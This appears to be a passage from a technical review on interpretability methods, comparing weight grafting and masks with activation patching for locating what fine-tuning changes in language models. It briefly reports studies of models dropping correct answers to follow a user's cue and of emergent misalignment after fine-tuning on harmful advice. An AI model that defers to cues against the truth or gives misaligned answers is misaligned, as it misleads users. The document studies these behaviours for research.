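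Replacing a component's weights or activations with zero gives the results that are hardest to interpret. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that weights and activations are seldom zero in normal use. Performance may therefore drop because the component mattered, or only because later layers received values unlike any that occurred in training. Activation patching avoids most of this problem by using values from a real input, but Hanna et al. knew of no similar technique for weights.

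A pretrained weight is close to a weight equivalent of a corrupted input, since it comes from a working model. Nief and colleagues get closer. They fine-tune one model on made-up film facts and another on text of the same form without those facts, then graft weights from the first model into the second. Whatever both models learned about the format cancels out, much as a well-chosen corrupted input cancels everything except the detail under study.

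### From a weight mask to a list of components

Comparing a mask with a circuit requires a common unit, usually the component, so the researcher first has to decide which weights belong to each component. For an MLP neuron, Sun and colleagues use the weights that compute its activation and the weights that write its output. For an attention head, they use only the query and output weights. They leave out keys and values because many recent models share those matrices between heads, so a change there would affect several heads at once.

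This rule would discard much of what Panigrahi and colleagues found, because their masks fell disproportionately on value matrices and LayerNorm. RoBERTa's heads do not share value matrices, so each value weight can be assigned to its head. LayerNorm weights belong to no single head or neuron, so it is fairest to report what share of the mask they make up.

The next step is to turn the selected weights into a list of components, and simply counting the selected weights in each one doesn't work. In RoBERTa-base, each head has about 197,000 weights and each MLP layer has 24 times as many. A random mask of 8,500 weights would select about 20 in each head and 470 in each MLP layer. If one selected weight were enough to include a component, a random mask would include every component. Dividing each count by the number expected at random, or adding up the weight scores within each component, works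 better.

Tied scores can also make two rankings look more alike than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 1,024 heads to predict steps in formal proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one whose training had held 75% of the weights at zero, ranking heads by how many selected connections each one had. The two models' top-ten lists had an overlap of 0.67, but many heads had equal counts, and the software listed tied heads in the same order for both models. Breaking ties at random cut the overlap to 0.03. Counts of masked weights are also whole numbers, so ties can inflate their overlap in the same way.

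When Sheng and Fu instead scored individual weights and added up the scores for each head, no ties occurred at the cut-off. The overlap was 0.0059, about the same as the 0.0053 expected by chance. Removing the top-ranked weights still did more damage than removing random ones in 16 of 18 tests, so the scores did identify weights that mattered.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

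J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If A has a items and B has b, both drawn at random from N, they share ab/N items on average. That gives an overlap of about

J_chance = (ab/N) / (a + b − ab/N)

which simplifies to k/(2N − k) when both sets have k items. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 possible edges in GPT-2 small, so two random circuits of 200 edges have an expected overlap of 0.003. For two random sets of 20 heads out of 144, it is 0.075. An overlap of 0.1 is therefore about thirty times the chance level for edges and barely above it for heads.

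Suppose a mask selects 20 heads in GPT-2 small and the published name-copying circuit has 26. Two random sets of these sizes would share 3.6 heads on average. If the mask and the circuit share 8, the overlap is low, at 8 of 38 distinct heads (0.21), but random sets would share 8 or more about 1% of the time under the hypergeometric distribution. Sharing 6 would be unremarkable, since random sets share at least that many about 12% of the time.

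Set sizes also limit the overlap score. If one set is ten times as large as the other, the overlap can't exceed 0.1, even when the large set contains the small one. Hanna and colleagues therefore also report recall, the share of one circuit's items that the other contains. Recall has the opposite bias, since a large enough set will contain most of any other set.

Overlap above chance is still weak evidence that two circuits support the same account of a model. Mahale ran the same circuit-finding software on the same task in GPT-2 small with thousands of defensible combinations of settings. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.14, about 45 times chance for a circuit of 200 edges. Yet the circuits supported different accounts of the model, since 41% were large and mostly in early layers, while 28% were small and mostly in late layers.

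A comparison also needs an upper limit, because two runs of one method rarely agree completely. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only the input tokens of a single copying task and found overlaps between the resulting circuits of 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model. A weight mask can hardly be expected to match a circuit better than circuits match each other. Sheng and Fu got 0.78 to 0.80 by repeating one extraction on the same model, but random selections of the same size in their 75%-sparse model scored 0.75 to 0.77. Their figures come from top-ten lists of connection groups, so they are not directly comparable with the circuit overlaps. An overlap is informative only alongside the overlaps from random sets and from repeated runs.

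### Why a weight does not pick out an edge

A circuit specifies edges as well as components, and a weight mask can't be matched to those directly. Leaving normalization aside, a component's weight score splits into one term per incoming edge, because its input x is the sum Σ_u y_u of all earlier outputs:

gᵀΔWx = Σ_u gᵀΔWy_u

The same ΔW appears in every term. A query weight in the last layer of GPT-2 small multiplies one coordinate of the residual stream, which 144 sources have written to, so changing that weight can alter 144 edges at once. Changing an output weight can also alter many edges, because every later component can read what the head writes. An activation method can cut these edges one at a time.

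Changing several weights together can be more selective than changing one. If one earlier component writes (1, 1) and another writes (1, −1), raising only the weight on the first coordinate by 1 adds 1 to what the layer receives from each. Raising both weights by 0.5 adds 1 from the first component and nothing from the second. A real model has little room for this, because the 132 earlier heads can each write along up to 64 directions, far more in total than the stream's 768 dimensions can keep separate.

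Agreement on components therefore does not establish agreement on the connections between them. To compare a mask with a circuit's edges, a researcher would have to run the model, record its activations, and compute each term gᵀΔWy_u separately.

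## Weight swaps and activation swaps compared on instruction following

Sun and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far, running weight swaps and cross-model activation swaps on the same models and prompts and scoring both in the same way. They studied instruction tuning, the fine-tuning stage that teaches a model to carry out a request instead of continuing the text. The two kinds of swap identified largely different components. Sun and colleagues concluded that some components hold what fine-tuning taught and others pass it along. Their data fit that interpretation, though part of the pattern would appear even without this difference in roles.

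### Six formatting rules and one internal score

Sun and colleagues used six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check: write without commas, give the answer a title in double angle brackets, split it into sections, wrap it in quotation marks, highlight a number of sections, and write in English using only capital letters. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. The base models often scored close to zero on these tasks.

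Patching experiments usually measure the logit of one correct token, but a rule such as "no commas" governs a whole answer. Sun and colleagues therefore took their measurement inside the model. They ran the tuned model on prompts with an instruction and on the same prompts without it, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at one layer and token position:

v = average of [z(with instruction) − z(without instruction)]

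They picked the layer by steering the base model. At each candidate layer they added enough of v to raise the base model's state to the tuned model's typical level, and they kept the layer where this best restored the behaviour. In the main setup, the chosen layers were layer 17 of 28, layer 20 of 32 and layer 27 of 40. The steered base models came close to the tuned ones, and two of them did slightly better on the title task. They used half of the prompts to find the direction and the other half to test components.

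The score F is the similarity between a model's state at the chosen layer and v. A component's restoration score is the share of the gap between the two models that one swap closes:

E = average of [F(base after the swap) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

If the base model scores 0.1, the tuned model 0.5 and the base model with one swapped component 0.2, then E is 0.25. The same formula applies whether the swap inserts the component's tuned activation or its tuned weights.

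A weight swap copies all of a neuron's weights but only the query and output weights of a head. In Llama-3.2-3B, that is 9,216 weights per neuron and 786,432 per head. Each neuron has three sets of weights because these models add a gate, a second set of reading weights that controls how much of the first set's result gets through.

### Middle-layer heads and shallow neurons

On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation swaps gave the highest scores to attention heads in the middle layers and to neurons near them, while weight swaps gave higher scores to neurons in the shallow layers. The top components from the two methods overlapped little. The larger models showed the same pattern.

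Sun and colleagues then checked whether the two lists were connected. For each of the 20 heads that activation swaps ranked highest, they calculated which change in the head's input would most raise F. They ranked neurons earlier in the model by how strongly their weight changes push the input in that direction, and compared the top 200 with the neurons that weight swaps had ranked highest. The table gives the share that matched, averaged over the six tasks.

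| Model | Best-matching head | Average of the top five heads | Average of all 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2% | 49.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 49.5% | 34.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.3% | 50.5% | 36.5% |

Lists of 5,000 neurons had averages of 35 to 37%, almost the same as lists of 200. In Llama-3.2-3B, two random lists of 5,000 would share less than 4% of their neurons, even if both came only from the layers below the one where F is measured. The match varied a lot between tasks. In that model, the 20-head average was 50.7% for capital letters, the paper's running example, but 24.6% for the no-commas rule.

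These figures support a link between the heads and the neurons, but some of the agreement is built in because both neuron rankings multiply the same weight changes by gradients of the same score. The weight score counts a neuron's influence on F by every route, while the tracing counts only the influence that arrives at one head's input. Tracing back from randomly chosen heads would show how much of the agreement is built in, but the tables don't include that comparison.

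### Ablation and restoration

Next, Sun and colleagues tested groups of components on the actual task. They ablated groups in the tuned model to test necessity, and copied the groups' tuned weights into the base model to test sufficiency. Upstream components come before the layer where F is measured, and downstream components come after it. For downstream components they used a different score, the KL divergence from the tuned model's next-token predictions. The table gives the results for the capital-letters task.

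| Components | Ablated in the tuned model | Weights copied into the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream heads ranked by activation swaps | Performance falls sharply | Little recovery |
| Upstream neurons ranked by weight swaps | Performance falls even more | Much stronger recovery |
| Downstream heads | Some matter | Weak recovery |
| Downstream neurons | Performance collapses quickly | Large recovery |

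The title task gave the same result in all three Llama models. A simpler version of the test, without the upstream/downstream split, showed a similar contrast between heads and neurons in Gemma 2 2B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. Sun and colleagues conclude that shallow neurons carry the instruction signal, middle-layer heads gather and route it, and late neurons turn it into text.

The restoration test favors the weight-ranked neurons because they were selected by copying weights, the same operation the test uses. Copying in the tuned weights of a head that passes on a signal from upstream does not help, so such heads were bound to do badly. The test is still informative because the neurons were chosen one at a time for their effect on F but judged together on whether the model followed the instruction.

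Upstream neurons also worked collectively. No single one accounted for the behaviour, but removing a fairly small set made it collapse abruptly. The downstream neurons' effects were closer to additive. Scores for single components can miss these collective upstream effects. The restored neurons were also partly specific to their task. When the researchers restored the top 2,000 upstream neurons for one task and tested all six, recovery was usually best on the task used to select them.

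Restoring the top 5% of heads and neurons recovered a substantial part of the skill, and the sets ranked by weights consistently outperformed those ranked by activations. This is a large selection for a weight mask. In Llama-3.2-3B it contains roughly 130 million weights, or 4% of the model, while the RoBERTa grafts used at most 0.01%. Sun and colleagues located components that carry the change but did not show that only a few weights inside them matter.

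### The gradient behind the neuron ranking

The researchers ranked neurons with the gradient estimate from the previous section and ran exact neuron swaps mainly to check it. The next table gives the share of top components that both methods selected and the time each took on three RTX 4090 GPUs.

| Model | Top 20 heads in common | Exact / gradient | Top 1,000 neurons in common | Exact / gradient |
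|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 6 minutes / 4 seconds | 80.1% | 25 hours / 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 18 minutes / 5 seconds | 53.3% | 5.6 days / 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66.0% | 52 minutes / 16 seconds | 49.0% | 20 days / 28 seconds |

There is little reason to approximate the swaps for heads, since the exact ones take less than an hour. For neurons in the two larger models, the estimate misses about half of those that exact swaps would select. The errors may also be uneven across layers. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in activation-side gradient estimates arises downstream of the patched component. If the same holds for weights, the scores of shallow neurons are the least reliable, because the most computation follows them. The recovery tests show that the selected neurons matter, but not that the list is complete or that the omitted neurons are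 equally shallow.

### Do weights show sources and activations show routes?

An activation score includes what a component inherits from upstream, so activation rankings tend to favor later layers even when no component specializes in routing. Suppose ten components form a chain, each passing on what it receives, and fine-tuning makes each of them add 0.1. Swapping the weights of any one component then restores 10% of the gain, while swapping activations restores 30% at the third component and 90% at the ninth. The activation ranking puts the last components first, although fine-tuning changed all ten equally. The concentration of activation scores in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence for a separate routing stage. The concentration of weight scores in shallow layers is better evidence, because the chain in this example would produce equal weight scores throughout.

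The weight swap leaves out each head's value weights. If fine-tuning changes what a head passes on by altering those weights, the activation swap includes that change but the weight swap doesn't, so the head would wrongly appear to only relay changes made elsewhere. Each head in Llama-2-13B has its own keys and values, so the weight swap could have included them. The masks found by Panigrahi and colleagues were concentrated in value matrices, which makes this omission a serious gap in the evidence that attention heads only route information.

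*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied a different behaviour, in which models abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". It used activation patching within each model, comparing prompts with and without the cue. In three models, resetting eight heads in the middle and late layers reversed 69 to 92% of the changed answers, while resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

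They then copied the base model's query and output weights for six heads from this circuit into the tuned model. If fine-tuning had written the habit into those heads, this should have weakened it. In Tulu-3-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of prompts on which the model gave the cued wrong answer rose from 0.80 to 0.81–0.82. In Gemma 2 2B it fell from 1.00 to 0.95–0.99. Copying the heads' shared key and value weights made no difference either, so in this case the small effect was not due to leaving them out.

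When Gupta and colleagues copied Tulu's MLP weights from just the first two layers into the base model, the rate rose from 0.21 to 0.57. Copying all of the first 12 layers raised it to 0.90. So the change was not in the heads that mattered in the activation swaps, and early-layer weights could supply it, much as Sun and colleagues would predict.

But it is not clear that those shallow weights hold the habit. The same 12 layers also raised the base model's accuracy without any cue from 0.03 to 0.72, because the base model could barely answer in chat format. Most of the base models tested already followed cues in plain text. A more natural reading is that the early layers let the model handle chat prompts, and existing heads then worked as before. The "source" of a fine-tuned behaviour can therefore be a change that lets an existing circuit work on new input.

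Gupta and colleagues also compared two later training stages. They ran each checkpoint with the attention patterns that the other produced in six middle layers. This moved the cue's effect 61 to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Attention in the middle layers therefore explains most of the difference in the cue's effect between the stages. That difference could still come from changed weights earlier in the model, since a layer's attention pattern depends on the vectors that reach it.

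The same question remains open in another study that relied on activation evidence alone. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three sets of harmful advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Each version then misbehaved on unrelated prompts, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir scored heads almost exactly as Sun and colleagues did, by patching fine-tuned activations into the original model and measuring movement along the fine-tuned model's own direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three versions.

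Replacing the top five heads' outputs with the original model's cut the rate of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model, and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect or none. The reverse patch, which put the five heads' outputs into the original model, closed only about a fifth to a half of the gap along the direction. These results show that the heads are necessary for much of the behaviour. But Haseeb and Tahir swapped no weights, so the change could be in the heads' own weights, or the heads could be passing on a change made elsewhere in the model.

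A third comparison, on mathematics, found little overlap. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its mathematics-specialized version. It ranked each module's output channels once by how much their activations differed between the models and once by how much their weights differed. The top 1% of the two rankings shared 3.8 to 5.6% of their channels, compared with 1% expected by chance. This fits the idea that weights and activations pick out different things, but neither ranking measured an effect on behaviour, and the size of a weight change was already a poor guide in the RoBERTa experiments.

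Some of the evidence points to attention rather than neurons. *Beyond Learning* (2026) transplanted parts of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B into its base version, and the successful transplants involved broad coordination across attention pathways. Sun and colleagues also used weight swaps to select attention heads in their larger models, and these heads attended far more to the instruction than the same heads did in the base model. They call this routing, but the heads were selected for their own changed weights. A component can therefore count as a source in the weight test even though it functions as a router.

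A weight swap shows only that a component's own fine-tuned weights help when the rest of the model is untuned. An activation swap shows only that the signal has reached a component by the time the model uses it. High activation-swap scores with low weight-swap scores suggest that the component relays the signal, provided the weight swap covered all of its weights. Whether a component counts as a source also depends on the unit of analysis. Sun and colleagues point out that they identify sources at the level of heads and neurons, and a finer division might split them further.

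### What the score takes for granted

The main comparison measures only movement towards the tuned model's own direction, so it would miss a swap that made the base model write in capitals some other way. Sun and colleagues repeated the capital-letters comparison on Llama-3.1-8B using KL divergence from the tuned model's predictions, and found nearly the same components. This shows that the result doesn't depend on the internal direction, but KL divergence still uses the tuned model as the standard.

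A bigger worry is that the researchers kept only the six IFEval tasks for which they could extract a usable direction, and dropped the rest because their directions were too weak. If one direction can switch on a rule, the model probably represents that rule compactly. Skills without such a direction might be spread differently, and these results don't show how.

The activation swap was also between models, so a head whose output is the same in both models scores zero, even if patching within one model would rank it high. The middle-layer heads in this study are therefore not the circuit that edge pruning would return for the tuned model, although some of them probably belong to it.

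Model merging offers some outside support for the weight scores. Sun and colleagues merged specialist models built on Llama-2-13B so that each head and neuron drew most heavily on the specialist with the highest weight score there. This gave the best average across benchmarks in three of four combinations. Merging the code and instruction specialists this way scored 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 40.3% for plain averaging. The scores are clearly useful, but the comparison had no merge guided by activation scores, so it can't show that weight scores find sources better than activation scores do.

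### The direct test that is missing

Sun and colleagues swapped whole heads and neurons. No study appears to have applied both a learned mask over individual weights and edge pruning to the same fine-tuned skill.

*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) introduced DiscoGP, the closest existing method, which searches jointly over weights and edges. But DiscoGP works on a single model, with no pretrained copy to supply replacement values. It is also designed to produce one combined circuit, whereas testing agreement requires two separate searches.

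*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* compares weight masks alone with weight and edge masks together on HuBERT, a pretrained speech model. Adding the edge mask raised accuracy on vowels from 84.9% to 89.2% but lowered it on consonants from 83.4% to 79.4%. The comparison measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the two masks select the same components. A test of that would need to account for a mask's ability to produce a fairly accurate classifier from untrained weights. When the researchers ran the search on a HuBERT with random weights, it reached 77.3% on 15 vowels, close to the intact pretrained model's 79.8%.

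Other studies combine the ingredients differently:

- *C-ΔΘ* (2026) starts from a circuit for refusing harmful requests and turns it into a weight mask. To make the conversion possible, it considers only edges that leave MLP output matrices, so that each selected component corresponds to one column of weights. It then trains only those columns.
- *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) learned a mask over single weights in a GPT-2 XL matrix that had been edited to change stored facts. Only 18% of the weights it removed were among the large changes that the edit had made. This compares a mask with the edit itself and not with a circuit.
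- *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) grafts weights in both directions between base and instruction-tuned models and also transplants activations. Its subject is how models revise their answers, and it uses swaps, not learned masks.

The missing test could be run on a small model. A researcher could fine-tune the model on one task, learn a grafting mask over the weight changes, and prune edges in the fine-tuned model using corrupted inputs. Repeating each search would show how much two runs of the same method agree. As a control, the researcher could run the mask search on weight changes from an unrelated fine-tuning run, to check whether it finds the skill there too.

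Sun and colleagues' results are a poor basis for predicting the outcome of this comparison. Their swaps identified neurons in shallow layers, while the RoBERTa masks clustered in the middle layers, partly on weights that the swaps did not cover. The models, tasks and methods all differed, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Their tracing experiment suggests measuring whether the masked weights feed the circuit's edges, as well as measuring overlap, because the masks and the circuit could contain different parts of the same path even if they have few components in common.

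## Weight swaps and activation evidence compared on newly learned facts

Sun and colleagues swapped each component's weights for the entire prompt. A fact links one name in the prompt to one name in the answer, so researchers can also test at which word the model retrieves it. Nief and colleagues did this by changing weights from token to token while a model read a sentence about a film it had recently learned about. They found that the fact could come from fine-tuned weights at either of two places in the sentence. In earlier activation experiments, attention appeared to play the main role in retrieving facts, but most of the apparent conflict arises because the methods measured different things.

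### Swapping weights one token at a time

An ordinary graft produces one new model, which then processes the whole text. In dynamic weight grafting the mask has an entry γ_c(t) for every weight matrix c and every token position t, so the model changes as it reads. For each token in turn, the program

1. copies in the fine-tuned version of every matrix that the mask selects at that position,
2. runs the model on that one token,
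3. saves the keys and values that the attention heads compute there, and
4. puts the pretrained matrices back.

An attention head reads earlier tokens by comparing its query with their keys, then using the results to take a weighted mix of their values. The program saves each token's keys and values, so later tokens read the ones produced by the weights in use at that token. If the fine-tuned weights process "Brad Pitt" and the pretrained weights process the rest of the sentence, later tokens can still use what fine-tuning added to the name. A location in this method is therefore a matrix at a token, such as the output weights of layer 14's attention heads at the last word.

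### What a patch overwrites

Nief and colleagues swapped weights instead of patching activations because a patch can break the answer without showing which layers retrieved it. In the prompt "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", the residual-stream vector at "with" helps the heads in early layers decide which earlier words to read. In late layers, it also contains the information the heads have gathered. If a researcher replaces this vector in the fine-tuned model with the pretrained model's, an early patch may disrupt the choice of which words to read, and a late patch deletes information already gathered. The answer breaks either way, so the researcher can't tell whether nearby layers retrieved the co-star's name or only carried it. A weight swap leaves the vector in place and changes only what a component does with it.

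This objection is strongest against patches to the whole residual stream. Patching a single component's output leaves the rest of the stream alone, but the output still reflects any changes upstream. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, showed how to separate the two by choosing a component's weights and its input independently. In the notation of the single linear layer, where x is the pretrained input and Δx is how much fine-tuning the earlier layers changed it, the options are:

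| Test | Component's weights | Component's input | First-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight swap | Fine-tuned | Pretrained | gᵀΔWx |
| Feng's downstream score | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | gᵀWΔx |
| Cross-model activation patch | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | gᵀ(ΔWx + WΔx + ΔWΔx) |

The method in the first row finds components that store the new fact, and the method in the second finds components that process the fact after other components have supplied it. Only the activation patch fails to separate these two roles. The overwriting problem therefore comes from copying finished activations, and a researcher can avoid it while still using activations.

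Feng and colleagues added a third score for components that fine-tuning did not need to change but that the changed layers rely on. They replace a component's output with a constant, such as its average, and measure the damage twice, once with pretrained weights in the later layers and once with fine-tuned ones. If the damage is greater with the fine-tuned weights, the component probably feeds the layers that hold the new fact.

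### A thousand films and two places to find them

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL (1.5B). They built three datasets of 1,000 films each: invented films with real actors, invented films with invented actors, and real films with shuffled casts. They used templates to turn each film into about ten short articles and question-answer pairs. At test time, the model had to name the co-star after a prompt such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with".

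The first experiments swapped all the weights at chosen token positions. Using the fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and at the last token, and the pretrained weights everywhere else, came close to full fine-tuned accuracy in all four models. The reverse, with pretrained weights at those two positions and fine-tuned weights everywhere else, scored about as badly as the pretrained model. This second swap tests whether the fine-tuned weights at those positions are necessary, which the RoBERTa grafting study did not test.

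The researchers call the two routes enrichment and recall. In enrichment, the fine-tuned weights add the new information to the actor's name as the model reads it, and pretrained weights at the end of the prompt can pick it out. In recall, pretrained weights process the name, and the fine-tuned weights at the last token retrieve the co-star from this ordinary representation of the actor. One route was sometimes enough, but in other cases the model needed both.

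The balance between the two routes differed across models. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Using fine-tuned weights everywhere except at the last token gave almost no correct answers in three of the models. GPT-2 XL did much better, so its weights at the actor's name seem to contribute more. The two routes together are therefore necessary in every model, but the last token on its own is necessary in only some.

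Two variations helped to rule out simpler explanations. The first test prompt ended in "with", which is part of the phrase that expresses the relation, so the effect might have come from that word and not from its position just before the answer. A question ending in "An actor named" gave similar results. When the researchers put the film's title into the prompt, swapping weights at the title alone was not sufficient. Swapping at both the title and the last token worked better than swapping at the last token alone in every model.

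The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rephrasings of each. The two positions together again nearly matched the fine-tuned model, although each was weaker alone. This is a useful but small check on the templates. *Localizing Finetuned Information in Transformers*, a shorter write-up of the work, acknowledges that some information about these films may already have been in Gemma's training data, and that the order of names in an article could affect the result.

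### What counts as a correct answer

All of these results use top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the first token of the right name is among the model's five most probable tokens. The researchers preferred it because a name can split into tokens in several ways, and because swapped models sometimes assign high probability to a name from the prompt or a common word such as "the".

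Top-5 accuracy is a generous measure. Nief and colleagues printed five randomly chosen predictions from Gemma with fine-tuned weights only at the last token. The right name ranked first, second, fourth and fifth in four of them, and outside the top ten in the other. Top-5 accuracy on this tiny sample is 80%, but top-1 accuracy is only 20%. In the fifth-place case, the model gave "John" a probability of 0.901 and the right name 0.008. Stricter cut-offs left the overall pattern the same but weakened the results for each route alone. The claim that one route can be sufficient therefore depends more on the measure than the claim that both together are sufficient.

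A low score is also ambiguous, because a swap might fail even if the selected weights hold the fact. The researchers suspect that mixing weights makes some models' predictions uncertain, so the models default to words that are common in any text. Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and added general text gave the same pattern, again with weaker individual routes.

### Separating the fact from the form of the question

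Swapping weights from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one transfers the format of the film articles along with the facts. To control for the format, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". They trained one model on sentences in which, for example, Werner Herzog always came before Nicolas Cage, and another on sentences with the names in both orders. Both models learned the format, the names and the films, but only the second learned to answer "Herzog" when given "Cage". Copying weights from the second model into the first should transfer little besides that ability.

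They made the swaps at the last token and treated the query, key and value weights separately from the output projection, which turns what the heads read into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Copying the output projection and the MLP layers worked nearly as well as copying all of attention and the MLP layers. In Gemma it worked better than copying whole layers, another sign that the scores of mixed models are noisy. Copying the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network, together with the output projection, recovered most of the performance. Leaving out the output projection and copying only the MLP layers lowered top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Within the MLP layers, both the reading and the writing weights were needed for a good result.

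Another experiment combined three models: the pretrained one, a "task" model fine-tuned on the same kind of text about other people and films, and a "relation" model fine-tuned on the facts being tested. At the last token, the researchers used the relation model's output projections and MLP layers, only in the second half of the network, and took the other attention weights from the task model. At the first actor's name, they used only attention weights from the task model. This hybrid reached 63% top-5 accuracy in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Since no weights at the actor's name had been trained on the tested facts, the facts must have come from the relation model's weights at the end of the prompt. Compared with changing weights only at the last token, adding task-trained attention at the name improved accuracy, while adding task-trained MLP layers there made almost no difference.

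Feng and colleagues separated facts from the use of facts in a different way. They taught OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion weights, made-up facts of the form "John Doe dax Tokyo", then taught it what followed from them, such as "John Doe wug the tiger", where each city had its own animal. They added the weight change from the second stage to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. This improved the average rank of the right animal for the new city from 9.13 to 1.13 among the possible answers, where 0 is best. Adding the weight change from a model trained directly on the animal sentences improved it only to 8.38. The second-stage weight change had therefore stored a way to get from a city to its animal, and not only the original answers.

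These localizations cover the output projections and MLP layers in the second half of Llama 3.2 1B, which make up roughly a third of the model, far more than the RoBERTa grafts used. The researchers also chose every swap by hand. Even with just one attention switch and one MLP switch per layer for each token, seven tokens and 16 layers allow more than 10⁶⁷ combinations, so smaller or quite different sets could work equally well. Training a mask searches more of that space. The mask in *One Mask to Rule Them All* reversed 80% of the factual edits it was trained on and over 70% of the others, but it did not have separate switches for each token.

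### Why attention looked more important before

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used only facts the models already got right. Blocking the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") across several neighbouring layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They also converted each layer's output at the last token into word scores and checked whether the model's final answer scored highest. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer passed this test on 68.2% of prompts, and at least one MLP layer passed on 31.3%.

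Nief and colleagues contrast this with their own results, in which late MLP layers and output projections were almost enough. The contrast is weaker than it looks, for three reasons.

First, blocking attention shows that the last token needs information from the subject. This must also be true in the weight experiments, but their swaps leave in place a working attention mechanism from a model that already knows the task. Attention could therefore be essential for every fact without needing new weights for a particular one. It would then score high in a knockout and low in a weight swap, like the unchanged second weight in the two-weight chain.

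Second, the output projection is part of attention. Geva and colleagues found that the combined value and output weights of the heads often mapped a subject to its attribute. They did so in 30.2% of the cases in which attention had extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J. Both studies therefore suggest that attention weights can store facts, and the weight swaps narrow this down to the output side. The remaining disagreement is about how much the MLP layers at the last token contribute. Geva and colleagues compared attention and MLP layers by reading their outputs, but a layer can help build an answer without that answer ranking first in its own output.

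The third reason is that the component-level weight results come from Gemma and Llama, while the activation results come from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. GPT-2 XL is the only model in both studies, and its weight swaps agree quite well with the activation evidence. Geva and colleagues found that early MLP layers enrich the subject's representation with related information. Removing ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share of subject-related words among the representation's top 50 by about 88%, while removing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. In the weight swaps, GPT-2 XL had the strongest enrichment route.

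Nief and colleagues suggest that newer models can retrieve a fact from a name that fine-tuning has not enriched because their attention is more expressive. This is a guess, since their four models also differ in size, training data, normalization and position encoding. Architecture does seem to affect how models recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers to recall at the subject's last token, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2 XL.

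### The same fact in two places

Feng and colleagues found the same two locations with their scores. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked which language people in his city speak. The important weight changes were in early and middle MLP layers at the person's name. When the new fact was "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and the question described Tokyo by one of its landmarks, the important changes were in late MLP layers at the last token. Late attention heads at the last token also held some of the information.

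They then froze some layers at their pretrained values during fine-tuning. The table gives the average rank of the right answer, where 0 is best and about 9 means the model has learned nothing.

| Frozen layers | Person's city: the fact itself | Person's city: language | City's mayor: the fact itself | City's mayor: via landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
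| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All 32 | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model learned the fact perfectly with either the early or the late layers frozen, so a test of direct recall can't show which layers normally store it. Location mattered when the model had to combine the new fact with something it already knew. The model had to store the new fact in the early layers if it needed the fact for the first step of its reasoning, and in the late layers if it needed the fact for the second. For the mayor question, freezing the early layers improved the result. Freezing shows only where the model can store a fact, but here the weight scores from ordinary fine-tuning indicate the same layers.

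Activation evidence from a single fine-tuned model supports the same conclusion. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught models new biomedical and academic facts. Qwen-2.5-3B recalled 99.7% of the biomedical facts but correctly answered only 11.4% of questions that required chaining two of them. The researchers then copied the model's residual-stream vector for the named entity from one layer to another within the same question. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 54.2%, compared with 18.4% when they copied a vector from an unrelated fact. The 54.2% is an upper limit because the best layers can't be known in advance, but the control shows that disturbing the model does not fully explain the gain.

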